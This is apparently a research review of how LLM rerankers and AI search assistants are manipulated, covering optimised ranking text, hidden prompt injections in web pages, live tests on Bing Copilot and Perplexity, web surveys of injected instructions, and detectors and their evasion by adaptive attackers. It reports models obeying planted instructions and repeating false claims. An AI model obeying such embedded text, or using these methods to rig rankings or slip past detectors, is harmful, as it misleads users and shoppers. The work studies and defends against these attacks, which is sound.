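An operator can't use the model's confidence to filter out its mistakes. On the 2019 queries, Gemma's average confidence was 0.989 when it wrongly called a passage relevant and 0.987 when it was right.

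### How optimised text works

Someone who can run a ranking model on their own computer can search for text that the model in particular responds to. The seller of the storage box, for instance, wants the model to begin its list with the box's name. If that name has m tokens, the program tries to minimise

ranking loss = −(1/m) × sum over the name's tokens of log(probability that the model writes the token)

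The loss is low when the model is likely to write the name first. Because the attacker has the model's weights, the program can estimate which changes to the added text would reduce the loss most. It tries the promising ones, keeps those that lower the loss and repeats, whether or not the resulting text makes sense.

Kumar and Lakkaraju used this approach in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024), and the resulting strings are largely unreadable. *StealthRank* (2025) tries to make the text more fluent as well. (These are the methods labelled STS and SRP in the Amazon pipeline test.) The third gradient-based method in that test, Rank Anything First or RAF, comes from Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*. It writes the addition one token at a time and minimises

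total loss = a × ranking loss + b × readability loss

The readability loss is high for a token that would be unlikely to come next in ordinary text. The method changes the weight b from token to token, giving readability more weight when the model is confident about the next token.

Xing and colleagues compared all three methods on lists of books, cameras and coffee machines, using four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They shuffled the products, whereas tests of the two earlier methods had always put the target last. If the added text has no effect, a product in a shuffled list of ten should have an average rank of 5.5.

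Across the 12 combinations of model and category, RAF's products had an average rank of about 3.7, compared with 5.7 for StealthRank's and 6.2 for Kumar and Lakkaraju's. Kumar and Lakkaraju's method did worse than 5.5 in every combination. Its earlier success may have depended heavily on the target being at the end of the list, where added text often has more influence. However, Xing and colleagues were testing their own method against its rivals, and they calculated the 5.5 rather than measuring it.

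RAF's advantage doesn't come from length. When the program optimised only for readability, products finished at an average rank of 5.81 on Llama-3.1-8B, so adding fluent filler didn't help. Optimising only for rank gave 5.01, and optimising for both gave 3.69. Xing and colleagues report that the search had difficulty converging without the readability term.

One of RAF's additions claimed that a book had won the Pulitzer Prize. The program couldn't check whether this was true, and its formula rewards only rank and fluency. It found, without being programmed to, that an impressive claim can lead a language model to rank a book higher.

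### Does it work on models the attacker can't inspect?

A shop's reranker may be secret, so an attacker might optimise text on an open model and hope that it works on the shop's too. Xing and colleagues tested this with added text for cameras, optimised on Llama-3.1-8B. The average rank was 3.37 on that model and between 3.32 and 3.92 on the three other small open models. They describe the text as partly effective on GPT-5.1, but the average rank there was 5.76, no better than their chance baseline of 5.5.

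Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, trained language models to write sentences that would raise a passage's rank when added to it. They first had a model write candidate sentences for a passage and used a MiniLM reranker to find which ones raised its rank. They then trained two large models on the best examples, and trained them further to prefer sentences that got a passage into the top ten. The added sentence had to stay on topic without containing or answering the query.

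They tested the method on passages that MiniLM had ranked 51st to 100th, and on the last five in a list of 1,000. The table gives the percentage of passages that reached the top ten with sentences from the better of the two trained models.

| Reranker | Type | MS MARCO, middle | MS MARCO, bottom | TREC DL 2019, middle | TREC DL 2019, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (used in training) | cross-encoder | 44.5 | 22.2 | 79.5 | 56.9 |
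| DistilRoBERTa | cross-encoder | 43.1 | 23.5 | 72.3 | 52.6 |
| ELECTRA | cross-encoder | 43.1 | 17.0 | 76.2 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | vector model | 27.6 | 4.6 | 53.7 | 26.5 |
| RankZephyr-7B | listwise LLM reranker | 19.0 | 5.6 | 41.1 | 23.5 |

The sentences worked almost as well on the two other cross-encoders as on MiniLM. All three were trained on MS MARCO, which may be why they share this weakness. The sentences were less effective on RankZephyr, but a single sentence that didn't answer the question still lifted about a fifth of the middle passages into its top ten on MS MARCO, and two fifths on the TREC queries.

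The MS MARCO figures are probably too low to be typical. Bigdeli and colleagues started with 1,000 queries and found strong examples for 875 of them. They used most of those for training, so the 200 test queries include all 125 for which they found none. These hard queries make up more than 60 percent of the test set but only 12.5 percent of the original sample.

The published procedure tries several sentences in several places and uses a ranker to pick the best version. An attacker who couldn't query a similar ranker would have to guess which version works best. A passage at rank 60 may also be reasonably relevant, so moving it to rank 8 isn't always harmful. Passages that rise from the bottom of the list are more worrying.

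A check for unnatural text wouldn't catch these additions. Bigdeli and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. The altered passages averaged 42.5 and the originals 45.1, so the altered ones were, if anything, slightly more natural.

None of the rankers in that study was a closed commercial model. Together with the GPT-5.1 result, this leaves little evidence that text optimised on small open models works on the strongest commercial ones. An attacker who can see the real system's rankings and revise the text in response, as in the CORE attack described earlier, is much more likely to succeed.

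### What rankers prefer when nobody is attacking

Rerankers can favor some text even when its author wasn't thinking about them. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had language models rewrite human-written passages without changing their meaning. Neural retrievers and rerankers tended to rank the rewritten versions above the originals, a preference known as source bias.

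Later work casts doubt on how general this preference is. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Balog and colleagues, which found that language models used to grade relevance had no general preference for machine-written text, even when it came from the same model family. Both results can be true, since a small ranker trained on search data may have learned different biases from a large general model.

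When Tamber and Lin added a random sentence to a short passage written by GPT-4o, MiniLM ranked the passage first in 35.5 percent of trials, compared with 0.4 percent for an altered passage from the collection. This gap is weaker evidence of source bias than it seems, because GPT-4o was told to write a perfectly relevant passage, and its passage apparently did not have to outrank an unaltered copy of itself. A fair test of source bias needs two versions of the same content, as in Dai and colleagues' design.

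Length may explain part of any preference for machine-written text. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten and lengthen passages, and kept only the versions that Gemini judged to have the same meaning. All four graders gave the shortened versions lower grades. Lengthening passages raised low grades but sometimes lowered high ones. Switching between active and passive voice made almost no difference. A wordy model could therefore get higher grades than a terse human writer even if being machine-written doesn't itself raise grades.

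Rankers and generators also seem to favor a close match to the query over signs of credibility. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models web pages that argued for opposite answers to a disputed question and looked at which answer the models adopted. A page's relevance to the question had a strong influence, while scientific references and a neutral tone, which people tend to value, had little. These models were answering questions, not ranking pages, but a reranker with the same preference would rank the same kind of page highly.

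### Topic, answer and truth

Yu and colleagues use "do goldfish grow" as an example query. Suppose a search for it finds three passages. The first is a guide to feeding goldfish. The second correctly states that goldfish can keep growing throughout their lives if conditions are right. The third is just as clear and confident, but it falsely claims that goldfish stop growing after their first year.

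All three passages are on topic, but only the second and third answer the question, and only the second answers it correctly. On the 0-to-3 scale, the feeding guide deserves a 1. A 3 is for a passage that is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, so a grader who doesn't know much about fish could properly give a 3 to both of the others.

The experiments so far mostly concern the difference between matching a query's topic and answering the query. A passage with the query stuffed into it looks on topic, and the sentences in *Led to Mislead* were on topic but deliberately didn't answer the question. A better reranker can avoid many of these mistakes because the query and the passage contain all the information it needs. For example, it can detect that a feeding guide never mentions growth.

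The passages don't contain what the reranker needs to choose between the two answers. It would need information about goldfish from its training. A large general model probably has that, but MiniLM has only 33 million parameters and was trained to match questions with passages. No model will have learned the true capacity of a bottle that went on sale yesterday. Reading the whole list at once would reveal that two passages contradict each other, and a model could favor the answer that most passages give, but someone can create that majority by planting several copies of the false passage.

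The false passage may even have an advantage, because it is short and absolute while the true one has a condition. But dedicated rerankers seem to have rarely been tested on matched true and false passages. The closest evidence is the experiment by Yao and colleagues described earlier, in which most models answered less accurately from pages chosen by relevance than from all the pages, apparently because choosing by relevance had concentrated the misleading ones. The best systems in the TREC health track did better, but they were built for that purpose.

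Asking the model to consider trust may not be enough. One prompt in the nine-model study told the model to rate the page's trustworthiness before giving its final grade. Four of the five strongest models accepted more passages with this prompt than with the short one. Claude 3 Opus called 71 percent relevant instead of 61 percent, while human judges had accepted about 33 percent. The prompt also differed in other ways, such as asking whether the passage would be useful for a report. Still, the model received only the query and the passage, with no web address or author, so it's hard to see what it could have based a trust rating on apart from the writing style.

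### Where honest rewriting ends

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimisation" in *GEO* (2023). They rewrote web pages and measured how prominently each page featured in the answer a language model wrote from a fixed set of sources. Adding quotations, statistics and references worked best, raising a page's visibility by up to 40 percent. Keyword stuffing did little. The experiment measured what a generator uses and cites, so it doesn't show that the same changes would lead a reranker to place a page higher.

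Much of the text written to look relevant is ordinary good writing, and readers benefit from a real statistic with its source. At the other extreme, unreadable strings and commands addressed to the ranker do nothing for readers.

The hard cases lie in between. A sentence like those in *Led to Mislead* may be fluent, on topic and even true, yet serve only to raise the passage's rank. Reading it does a shopper almost no harm, but the shopper may never see a better product that it pushed off the page. RAF's additions were sometimes just stock phrases about stainless steel and ease of use, which honest sellers routinely write.

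Whether product text written to look relevant is manipulation depends on whether its claims are true, whether people see the same text as the reranker, and whether the product suits the query. If the listing is accurate, a reranker may be able to judge whether the product suits the query, but it can't judge from wording alone whether the claims are true or whether people see the same text.

Suppose two sellers each write that their bottle holds 24 ounces and is dishwasher safe. One seller tested the bottle and the other made the claims up. If the listings are otherwise identical, a pointwise reranker has to give them the same score, however large or well trained it is, because it receives the same input for both. A listwise reranker can put one above the other, but it has no basis for choosing the honest one. The shop can find out which listing is honest by testing the bottles or waiting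 for returns.

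## What has been seen in live search systems

Researchers have changed the answers of public AI search assistants by adding text to web pages, but the main controlled tests date from 2024 and mostly used pages that the assistant was certain to read. A survey of the open web found instructions aimed at AI systems on about one page in 124,000, and only about a tenth of the instructions it collected tried to promote something. Outsiders see only the final answer, so they can rarely tell from this evidence whether a reranker made the mistake.

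### Invented cameras on Bing Copilot

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news sites on their own domain. Some pages contained an instruction in tiny white text to recommend only that page's product. They then asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search assistant, to look for the products on that domain and recommend one. They named the domain because new pages would not have ranked high enough in an ordinary search, and because this kept the fake products out of other people's results.

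Copilot always recommended both of two similar cameras when neither camera's page contained an instruction. When one camera's page contained an instruction, Copilot recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other, mainly because it often left the other out.

The invented cameras also competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Copilot recommended the invented camera 34.0 percent of the time without an instruction and 59.4 percent with one. It recommended the real cameras 57.9 percent of the time.

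The wording of the added text mattered here too. The attacker's camera was the only product in 36 percent of answers when the text echoed the user's request, and in at most 9 percent otherwise.

With four competing products, each seller gained by adding an instruction, whatever the others did. But when several sellers added one, Copilot recommended all of their products less often. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through the search assistant Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything.

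An instruction on one page can also promote another page. Nestaas and colleagues put an instruction on one page for Copilot to cite only an invented newspaper hosted elsewhere. This worked at most 25 percent of the time, and it worked best when Copilot read the page with the instruction last. A reranker that moves such a page down without removing it might therefore help the attacker. In 80 percent of the successful trials, Copilot's answer didn't mention the page with the instruction.

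In one test, the researchers added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. The page already ranked near the top in searches for the laboratory's name. The test used an ordinary search, so nobody directed the assistants to the footnote. GPT-4o and Perplexity repeated the claim, and Copilot and Perplexity often failed to cite the laboratory's main website, which was the highest-ranked result. This is only one example, on a topic with few competing pages.

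### From GPT-4 to Perplexity

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, tested whether text written to manipulate one model would also work on another company's system. They collected manufacturers' pages for eight brands in each of 50 product categories and asked models for recommendations. A product scored 8 if the model mentioned it first, 7 if it came second, and so on, or 0 if the model left it out. They tried to promote the product with the lowest average score in each category.

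Their method adapts an earlier technique called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), as does the attack called TAP in the Amazon pipeline test. An attacking model writes several versions of the added text, and a program tries each one twice on the target model. The program keeps the versions with the best average scores, and the attacking model uses those results to write new ones. The search ends early if a version's average score is above 7.

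| Model | Average gain in score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.13 | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| Perplexity Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54% |

The last column shows each gain as a share of the distance to first place. For example, a product that rises from 3 to 6 has made 60 percent of the possible gain.

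Sonar Large Online was a Perplexity model that could read live web pages. Pfrommer and colleagues tested it with text they had written to attack GPT-4 Turbo. They repeated the text 15 times in each altered page, in case the system read only parts of the page, then put the pages online at random addresses and gave Sonar the addresses. The test therefore covers how a commercial system reads and compares pages, but not whether its search would have found them. They have only anecdotal evidence for Perplexity's full search tool.

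GPT-4 Turbo's result is surprising because its normal recommendations depended heavily on product names and very little on page content. It still moved products up by five places when their pages contained the added text. A model whose recommendations seem to depend little on a page's description of a product may still follow an instruction on that page.

Nestaas and colleagues reported their findings to the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft acknowledged the problem and began building further protections. The companies have since changed their models, so these figures are not current success rates.

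### Why a model can read text that visitors never see

A web browser uses a page's styling rules to determine which text to show, and in what size and colour. Many AI systems instead use an extractor, a program that pulls the words out of the page's code without displaying the page. If the extractor ignores the styling, white text on a white background reaches the model in the same form as any other text.

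In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions, one in a visible note and five hidden in different ways. The extractor dropped the two in a code comment and an image description. It kept the visible note and the three hidden in white text, an element one pixel wide, and a block set not to display. Visitors saw a subscription price of £52, while the model received that price and a request to say the service was free.

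Other systems may pass more to the model. Web servers send each page with headers, which are lines of technical information that browsers don't display, and some agents' tools show these to the model. Microsoft also warns of instructions written in non-printing characters.

A site can send AI systems a different page from the one it shows people. In October 2025, the security company SPLX showed that a site could do this with a one-line check of who was requesting the page, according to webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026). AI crawlers received invented content and repeated it as fact.

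Once the extractor has discarded the styling, a text reranker can't tell which sentences a visitor would have seen. An operator that wants to filter out hidden text has to do so before that step. The next section considers this defence.

### How common injected instructions are

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched pages at 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The pages were from October 2025 and came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. The researchers confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, spread over 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample.

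Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. Fifty-four templates account for 95 percent of the instructions. About half of the hosts used the same template, so the instructions probably have far fewer writers than hosts.

About 70 percent of the instructions were in places that browsers don't display, such as headers and comments. Of the rest, 59 percent were hidden by styling, 5 percent were visible when the researchers checked, and most of the others had disappeared. The researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, a common minimum for comfortable reading, so some of the hidden text may have been faint but legible.

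In the Common Crawl sample, site operators wrote about 81 percent of the instructions. Another 18 percent were in material that outsiders had posted, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Shopping and job sites had higher rates of these instructions than most other kinds of site, even among some of the more popular domains.

*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined only headers, from 217,097,223 responses in Common Crawl's September 2026 collection. It found 7,959 sites with headers addressed to AI systems. Most of these headers directed agents to another resource, usually an llms.txt file, which describes a site for AI systems. Only 30 sites had headers containing injection attempts, and 22 of those attempts were pranks. Andrews works for Signals Corps, which sells security software for AI agents.

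Injection also seems rare in llms.txt files themselves. Signals Corps later read the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites and found injection attempts in two. Search Engine Journal reports that Common Crawl's own analysis found ten files that met its strictest test. Perhaps few AI systems read these files anyway. Common Crawl cites a study of 137,210 domains in which 97 percent of the llms.txt files received no requests.

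All these surveys undercount manipulation. A search for typical phrases misses unusual wording and instructions in many other languages, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. A site can also show its instructions only to particular AI agents. Most importantly for ranking, the surveys count only commands, so they would miss a page like those in the CORE attack, which reads as a buying guide and contains no command.

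### Promotion and other aims

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by purpose. Some had more than one, so the numbers in this table add up to more than 15,387.

| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task for an unclear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
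| Promote something or improve its reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Only the promotional instructions are closely related to ranking, and a few sites account for many of them. Instructions to promote content or products appear 1,040 times, but on only 35 hosts. A single host accounts for nearly all of the 542 instructions telling an AI system to cite a page as a source. Another 48 instructions promote job candidates.

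Google's security researchers also found promotional instructions in Common Crawl, including an elaborate one that seemed to come from an automated search-optimisation tool. Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but that category covers data theft and destruction, so the increase doesn't show that promotional injection is growing.

Some attackers want more than a high rank. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Such an attack can succeed without changing any ranking.

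Some companies have also tried to promote themselves without going through search, by hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens an assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asks it to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Thwarts AI Prompt Injection Attacks Aimed To Manipulate AI Engines* (2026) reports that Microsoft has added protections to Copilot. The instruction reaches the assistant through the user's click, so no retriever or reranker can block it.

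### How often the instructions work

Most of the instructions found on the web seem to have little effect. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with the pages supplied in four formats. The models obeyed in 3.9 percent of trials with plain text, 1.1 percent with the page's code, 1.1 percent with a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2 percent with the server's full response.

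The low rates for code and full responses are partly misleading because models often failed to produce a usable answer. This happened in 20 percent of trials with code and 26 percent with full responses, which were too long for some models. In plain text, the format closest to what most rerankers read, small models obeyed 8 percent of the time, and the other groups averaged between 2.4 and 3.4 percent.

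The laboratory tests described earlier had success rates above 90 percent for many models. Those tests used instructions written specifically to change a ranking, while many of the instructions on the web ask for random numbers or a story. The web sample may also understate the effect of an instruction that reaches the model, because conversion to plain text removes headers and comments and may have removed some of the 100 instructions with them. A trial counted as a success only if the model followed the instruction instead of summarising the page, so a slightly more favourable description of a product could go uncounted.

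In October 2026, Andrews tested whether three Claude models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would follow instructions placed in headers. The models noticed the instructions but by default did not act on them. When the user had asked them to do as the site directed, they complied in seven of nine runs. Nine runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference suggests that the user's prompt matters a great deal.

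None of these results gives a success rate for promotional instructions in live search. Calculating one would require knowing how often pages with such instructions appear among the candidates for real queries, and how often they then change the answer. An instruction on one page in 124,000 could still matter if many people search for the product that page covers.

### What search operators now forbid

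Bing added a rule against prompt injection to its webmaster guidelines in mid-2024. Under the rule, a site that tried to inject instructions into Bing's language models could lose rank or disappear from the results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024). In February 2026, Bing expanded the rule into a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation. Search Engine Journal reported that the new guidelines also cover content designed to trigger citations or AI responses.

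Google changed its spam policies on 15 May 2026 to make clear that they apply to AI-generated answers in its search engine. The change added no new prohibitions, as PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) points out. Google already banned white text on a white background, text positioned off the screen and pages that show search engines something different from what visitors see. It allows hidden text that has a legitimate use, such as collapsed sections and descriptions for screen readers.

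These rules show that both companies consider the problem serious enough to address, but not how often it occurs or how many sites they have penalised. Each company's rules apply only to its own search results, so a shop that indexes its sellers' listings and rents a reranker has to write and enforce its own.

### Which stage made the mistake?

In early 2026, a BBC journalist got Google's AI results to name him the best hot-dog-eating tech journalist. *Google ai search spam policy* (thevergetoday.pages.dev) gives this as an example of tactics such as biased "best of" lists. This was clearly not an established distinction, but the wrong answer doesn't mean that any particular ranking model failed. Hardly any honest page would discuss the question, so a retriever could have found the most relevant page available and a reranker could have correctly put it first, after which the generator would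 have repeated the page's claim.

The GitHub footnote is only slightly easier to interpret. The page already ranked well, which suggests that the footnote mainly affected the model that wrote the answer. But outsiders don't know what text Copilot or Perplexity took from the page, or whether another model reordered the results first. Pfrommer and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by giving Sonar the addresses directly, though this left out the search.

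An operator could find the cause if it logged, for each query, the extracted text of the candidates, the retriever's list, the reranker's input and output, the documents sent to the generator and the final answer. It would also need to log the model versions and prompts, because the same query may give a different result after an update.

Suppose a shop's assistant recommends the storage box from the earlier example to someone looking for a water bottle. The operator can restore the listing's original text and run the query again. If the listing no longer appears among the candidates, the added text helped it get through retrieval. If both versions are candidates but only the altered one reaches the top five, the text influenced the reranker. If both reach the top five but the assistant recommends only the altered one, the text probably influenced the generator. The operator should repeat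 each run several times because the models' output can vary. The text may also have influenced more than one stage.

Website owners can see much less. A server log shows that an AI crawler fetched a page, but not where the page ranked. *Microsoft Copilot*, a guide on a consultant's website, describes Bing as the only operator that reports AI citations to publishers. A citation shows that a page contributed to an answer, but the owner of an uncited page can't tell whether a reranker rejected it or the retriever never found it.

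A specially designed log can show that an agent obeyed an instruction. In *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026), hidden text on a personal website asked visiting agents to request a particular address and include a code and their own name. A request with both was strong evidence that an agent had read and obeyed the text. The server logged 59 requests in 11 days, including 11 from testing and setup. Such a log can't show whether an agent obeyed an instruction to prefer one product in a ranking, because obeying it produces no request to the website.

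Search operators could report how many known planted pages were among the candidates, how many the reranker placed above the cut-off and how many changed the answer. They could do this without revealing individual queries or the details of their defences. Figures on the pages that failed matter as much as figures on those that succeeded, because the public does not see the planted pages that a reranker pushes out of the results.

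## Which defences work, and what each one assumes

Several defences stop planted commands, but most of those tested fail when an attacker adapts to them. Persuasive text without a command is harder to stop, and the most promising defences against it use evidence from outside the document.

Suppose two sellers each want the storage box from the earlier example to top a search for water bottles. One, a command attacker, adds an instruction addressed to the model, while the other, a persuasion attacker, adds claims that the box is the best choice. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model ranked local businesses, such as restaurants, from a fixed set of web pages. An attacking model then edited one page up to 20 times to get a chosen business into first place.

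Visible claims succeeded in 10 of 12 trials and visible commands in 2 of 12. With unedited pages, the business never came first in 160 runs. The comparison covers only two queries, and the models were writing recommendations, not working as separate rerankers. Still, a defence that stops only commands would miss the claims, which succeeded more often in these trials.

| Defence | Against the command attacker | Against the persuasion attacker | What the operator relies on |
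|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on who may write | Keeps outsiders out | Keeps outsiders out | Honest contributors, secure accounts |
| Visible text only | Removes hidden commands | Removes hidden claims only | Writers being unwilling to show readers their manipulation |
| Detector | Good on familiar commands | Good on familiar styles only | New attacks resembling the training examples |
| Separate scoring | Protects rivals' scores | No protection | A document doing most of its harm through its effect on others |
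| Training to separate instructions from data | Good until the attacker adapts | No protection | Software labelling untrusted text correctly |
| Combining separate answers | Good if few documents are planted | Some protection on factual questions | Most documents being honest and independent |
| Outside reliability signals | Limit the gain | Limit the gain | Signals costing more to forge than a high rank is worth |

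### Limits on who may write to the index

A document that never enters the index can't be retrieved, so access limits work against both attackers. The limits take staff time to run, and they keep out useful documents that nobody gets round to approving.

Outsiders can often add documents to collections that seem closed. Chang and colleagues added one malicious email to an employee's mailbox from the Enron archive, a public collection of real company emails. They asked a team of GPT-4o agents ordinary questions about the mail. In 80 percent of trials with the best version of the attack, the agents ran a program that stole access keys. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, describes a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In 2025, a single crafted email could make Copilot leak data without the user clicking anything.

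Human review catches garbled text more easily than fluent text. In a small study for *SilentRetrieval*, reviewers thought 78 percent of its planted passages would probably survive review, compared with 12 percent of those from an older, less fluent attack. Review also has to be extremely thorough. In a test based on a collection of 21 million passages, planted passages made up only 0.016 percent of the total but reached the retriever's top ten for 74.2 percent of the questions they targeted.

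An operator can also limit how often people edit their documents. In Caville and colleagues' 124 trials, the text reached first place on the first attempt in 12 and within 20 attempts in 62. If a shop re-indexed edited listings once a week, those 20 attempts would take nearly five months.

Sellers could still practise on another model. Texts developed on Haiku got the business ranked first in only about 20 percent of runs on Sonnet. Texts developed on Sonnet worked on Haiku every time, although Caville and colleagues could test this on only one query. A seller with access to a stronger model than the shop's may therefore need few attempts on the shop itself.

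### Keeping only the text a reader can see

An operator can remove hidden text by opening each page in a browser and keeping only the words that appear at a readable size and contrast. This takes longer than reading the page's code, and a strict filter removes legitimate image descriptions and collapsed sections.

The filter would block some routes by which text commonly reaches the model. Of the 110 pages that Caville and colleagues collected, 101 passed metadata to the model and 96 passed image descriptions, neither of which visitors normally see. Claims in unencoded metadata put the business first in 9 of 16 trials, and edits to image descriptions and link titles did so in 5 of 20.

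But the filter would leave the visible claims, which had the highest success rate. It works best against commands to an AI model, because a seller may not want shoppers to see them in the product description, whereas false claims about the product are meant for shoppers too.

Attackers can use images as well as visible text if the model reads both. Rijo reports a benchmark test in which researchers changed only a product's image. The share of trials in which an AI agent chose the product rose from 10 to 77 percent.

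### Detectors

A detector, or guard, is a model that classifies text as safe or suspicious. The operator can run it on each document once, during indexing, or on each list of candidates. Yin and colleagues tested three ready-made guards on the seven attacks from their Amazon pipeline. They also tuned the smallest guard, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, on examples from 104 queries.

They measured performance with

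F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of attacked documents that set off an alarm. F1 is high only if both are high. The table gives F1 in percent for a test with equal numbers of attacked and clean documents.

| Attack | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | Prompt Guard 2 | Prompt Guard 2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
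| Plain instruction | 21.0 | 1.5 | 95.6 | 98.6 |
| CORE, review style | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 98.1 |
| CORE, reasoning style | 11.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 98.6 |
| TAP | 19.7 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 95.4 |
| SRP | 25.7 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 98.4 |
| RAF | 21.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 90.4 |
| STS | 73.8 | 1.5 | 80.6 | 98.6 |

The ready-made guards almost entirely missed CORE's two styles, which were the most successful attacks in the full pipeline. This isn't surprising, since CORE's text reads like a buying guide or a customer review. Prompt Guard 2 detected plain instructions very well, but those attacks were much less successful.

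The tuned guard averaged 96.9 percent, which is impressive for a model with 86 million parameters. But Yin and colleagues trained and tested it on the same seven attacks, changing only the queries. The result shows that it can recognise these attacks on new products, but leaves open whether it can recognise a new attack. CORE's text was probably easy to learn because the method gives its writing model a worked example with a distinctive structure. The guard might miss the same content written in another structure, and it might flag a similar guide written by an honest seller.

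### Why most alarms would be false

Attacked documents are much rarer in practice than in a balanced test. Yin and colleagues also tested the tuned guard on candidate lists in which about one document in ten was attacked. Its average F1 fell to 81.2 percent, and its false discovery rate, the share of its alarms that were false, was 29.2 percent.

The guard's false-alarm rate, the share of clean documents it flags, can be calculated from these numbers. A false discovery rate of 29.2 percent means a precision of 70.8 percent. With an F1 of 81.2 percent, recall must then be about 95 percent. In a set of 1,000 documents, 100 of them attacked, the guard flags 95 of the attacked documents. Those are 70.8 percent of all alarms, so there are 134 alarms, of which 39 are false. The false-alarm rate is 39 out of 900 clean documents, or 4.3 percent.

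Now suppose only one document in a thousand is attacked. Among 100,000 documents, the guard still finds 95 of the 100 attacked ones, but it also flags about 4,300 of the 99,900 clean ones (4.3 percent), so about 98 percent of its alarms are false.

Yin and colleagues attribute the higher false discovery rate in the lists to the rarity of attacks, which explains most of the increase. The balanced test implies that the guard flags just under 3 percent of clean documents. At that rate, about 20 percent of alarms would be false if one document in ten were attacked. The rest of the increase may have occurred because the guard flagged a larger share of the clean documents in these lists, or because attacked documents were slightly rarer than one in ten. If one document in a thousand were attacked, about 97 percent of alarms would be false even at the rate implied by the balanced test.

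A shop that automatically removed every listing the tuned guard flagged would lose 43,000 of every million honest ones. If those listings were spread evenly, about a third of searches with ten honest candidates would lose at least one. The tuned guard would be better used to choose listings for a closer check. The untuned Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms in either test, so a shop could reasonably let it block plain instructions automatically.

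### Attackers who know about the detector

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. One of their methods was a program that repeatedly rewrites an attack and keeps the most successful versions. Four of the defences were detectors, and the program had access to each detector's verdict and confidence. It succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against Prompt Guard and two other detectors, and 71 percent of the time against PIGuard, the most resistant of the four.

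Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many harmless documents. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Their attackers tried to make AI agents take harmful actions, so the percentages don't carry over directly to ranking. But a seller gets useful feedback from a shop's public results.

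Simpler filters have the same problem. Chang and colleagues confirmed that their planted text had higher perplexity than clean documents, but repeating the text lowered its perplexity below theirs, and the attack still worked. Rewording the user's query before retrieval reduced the share of planted texts that reached the top five by less than ten percentage points on most collections. That benefit disappeared when the attacker optimised the text for several wordings at once.

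### Scoring candidates separately

Qian and colleagues found a weakness that Yin and colleagues trace to rankers that compare several documents at once. Pointwise scoring rates each document separately, so the storage box's text can affect only the box's own score.

That may be enough for both attackers. The persuasion attacker doesn't have to change anything, and the command attacker only has to replace "prefer this document" with a request for the top grade. Some models followed such requests in the earlier grading tests.

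The main drawback of scoring listings separately is losing the better rankings that larger models can produce by comparing them. A shop could score every listing separately, then compare only the best ones from sellers it has vetted. It could also look for listings that rank far higher in a comparison than on their own scores. A large gap might point to text written to influence the comparison, though it could also be a harmless effect of the other candidates.

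### Training models to keep instructions apart from data

The easiest way to separate instructions from data is to change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95 percent.

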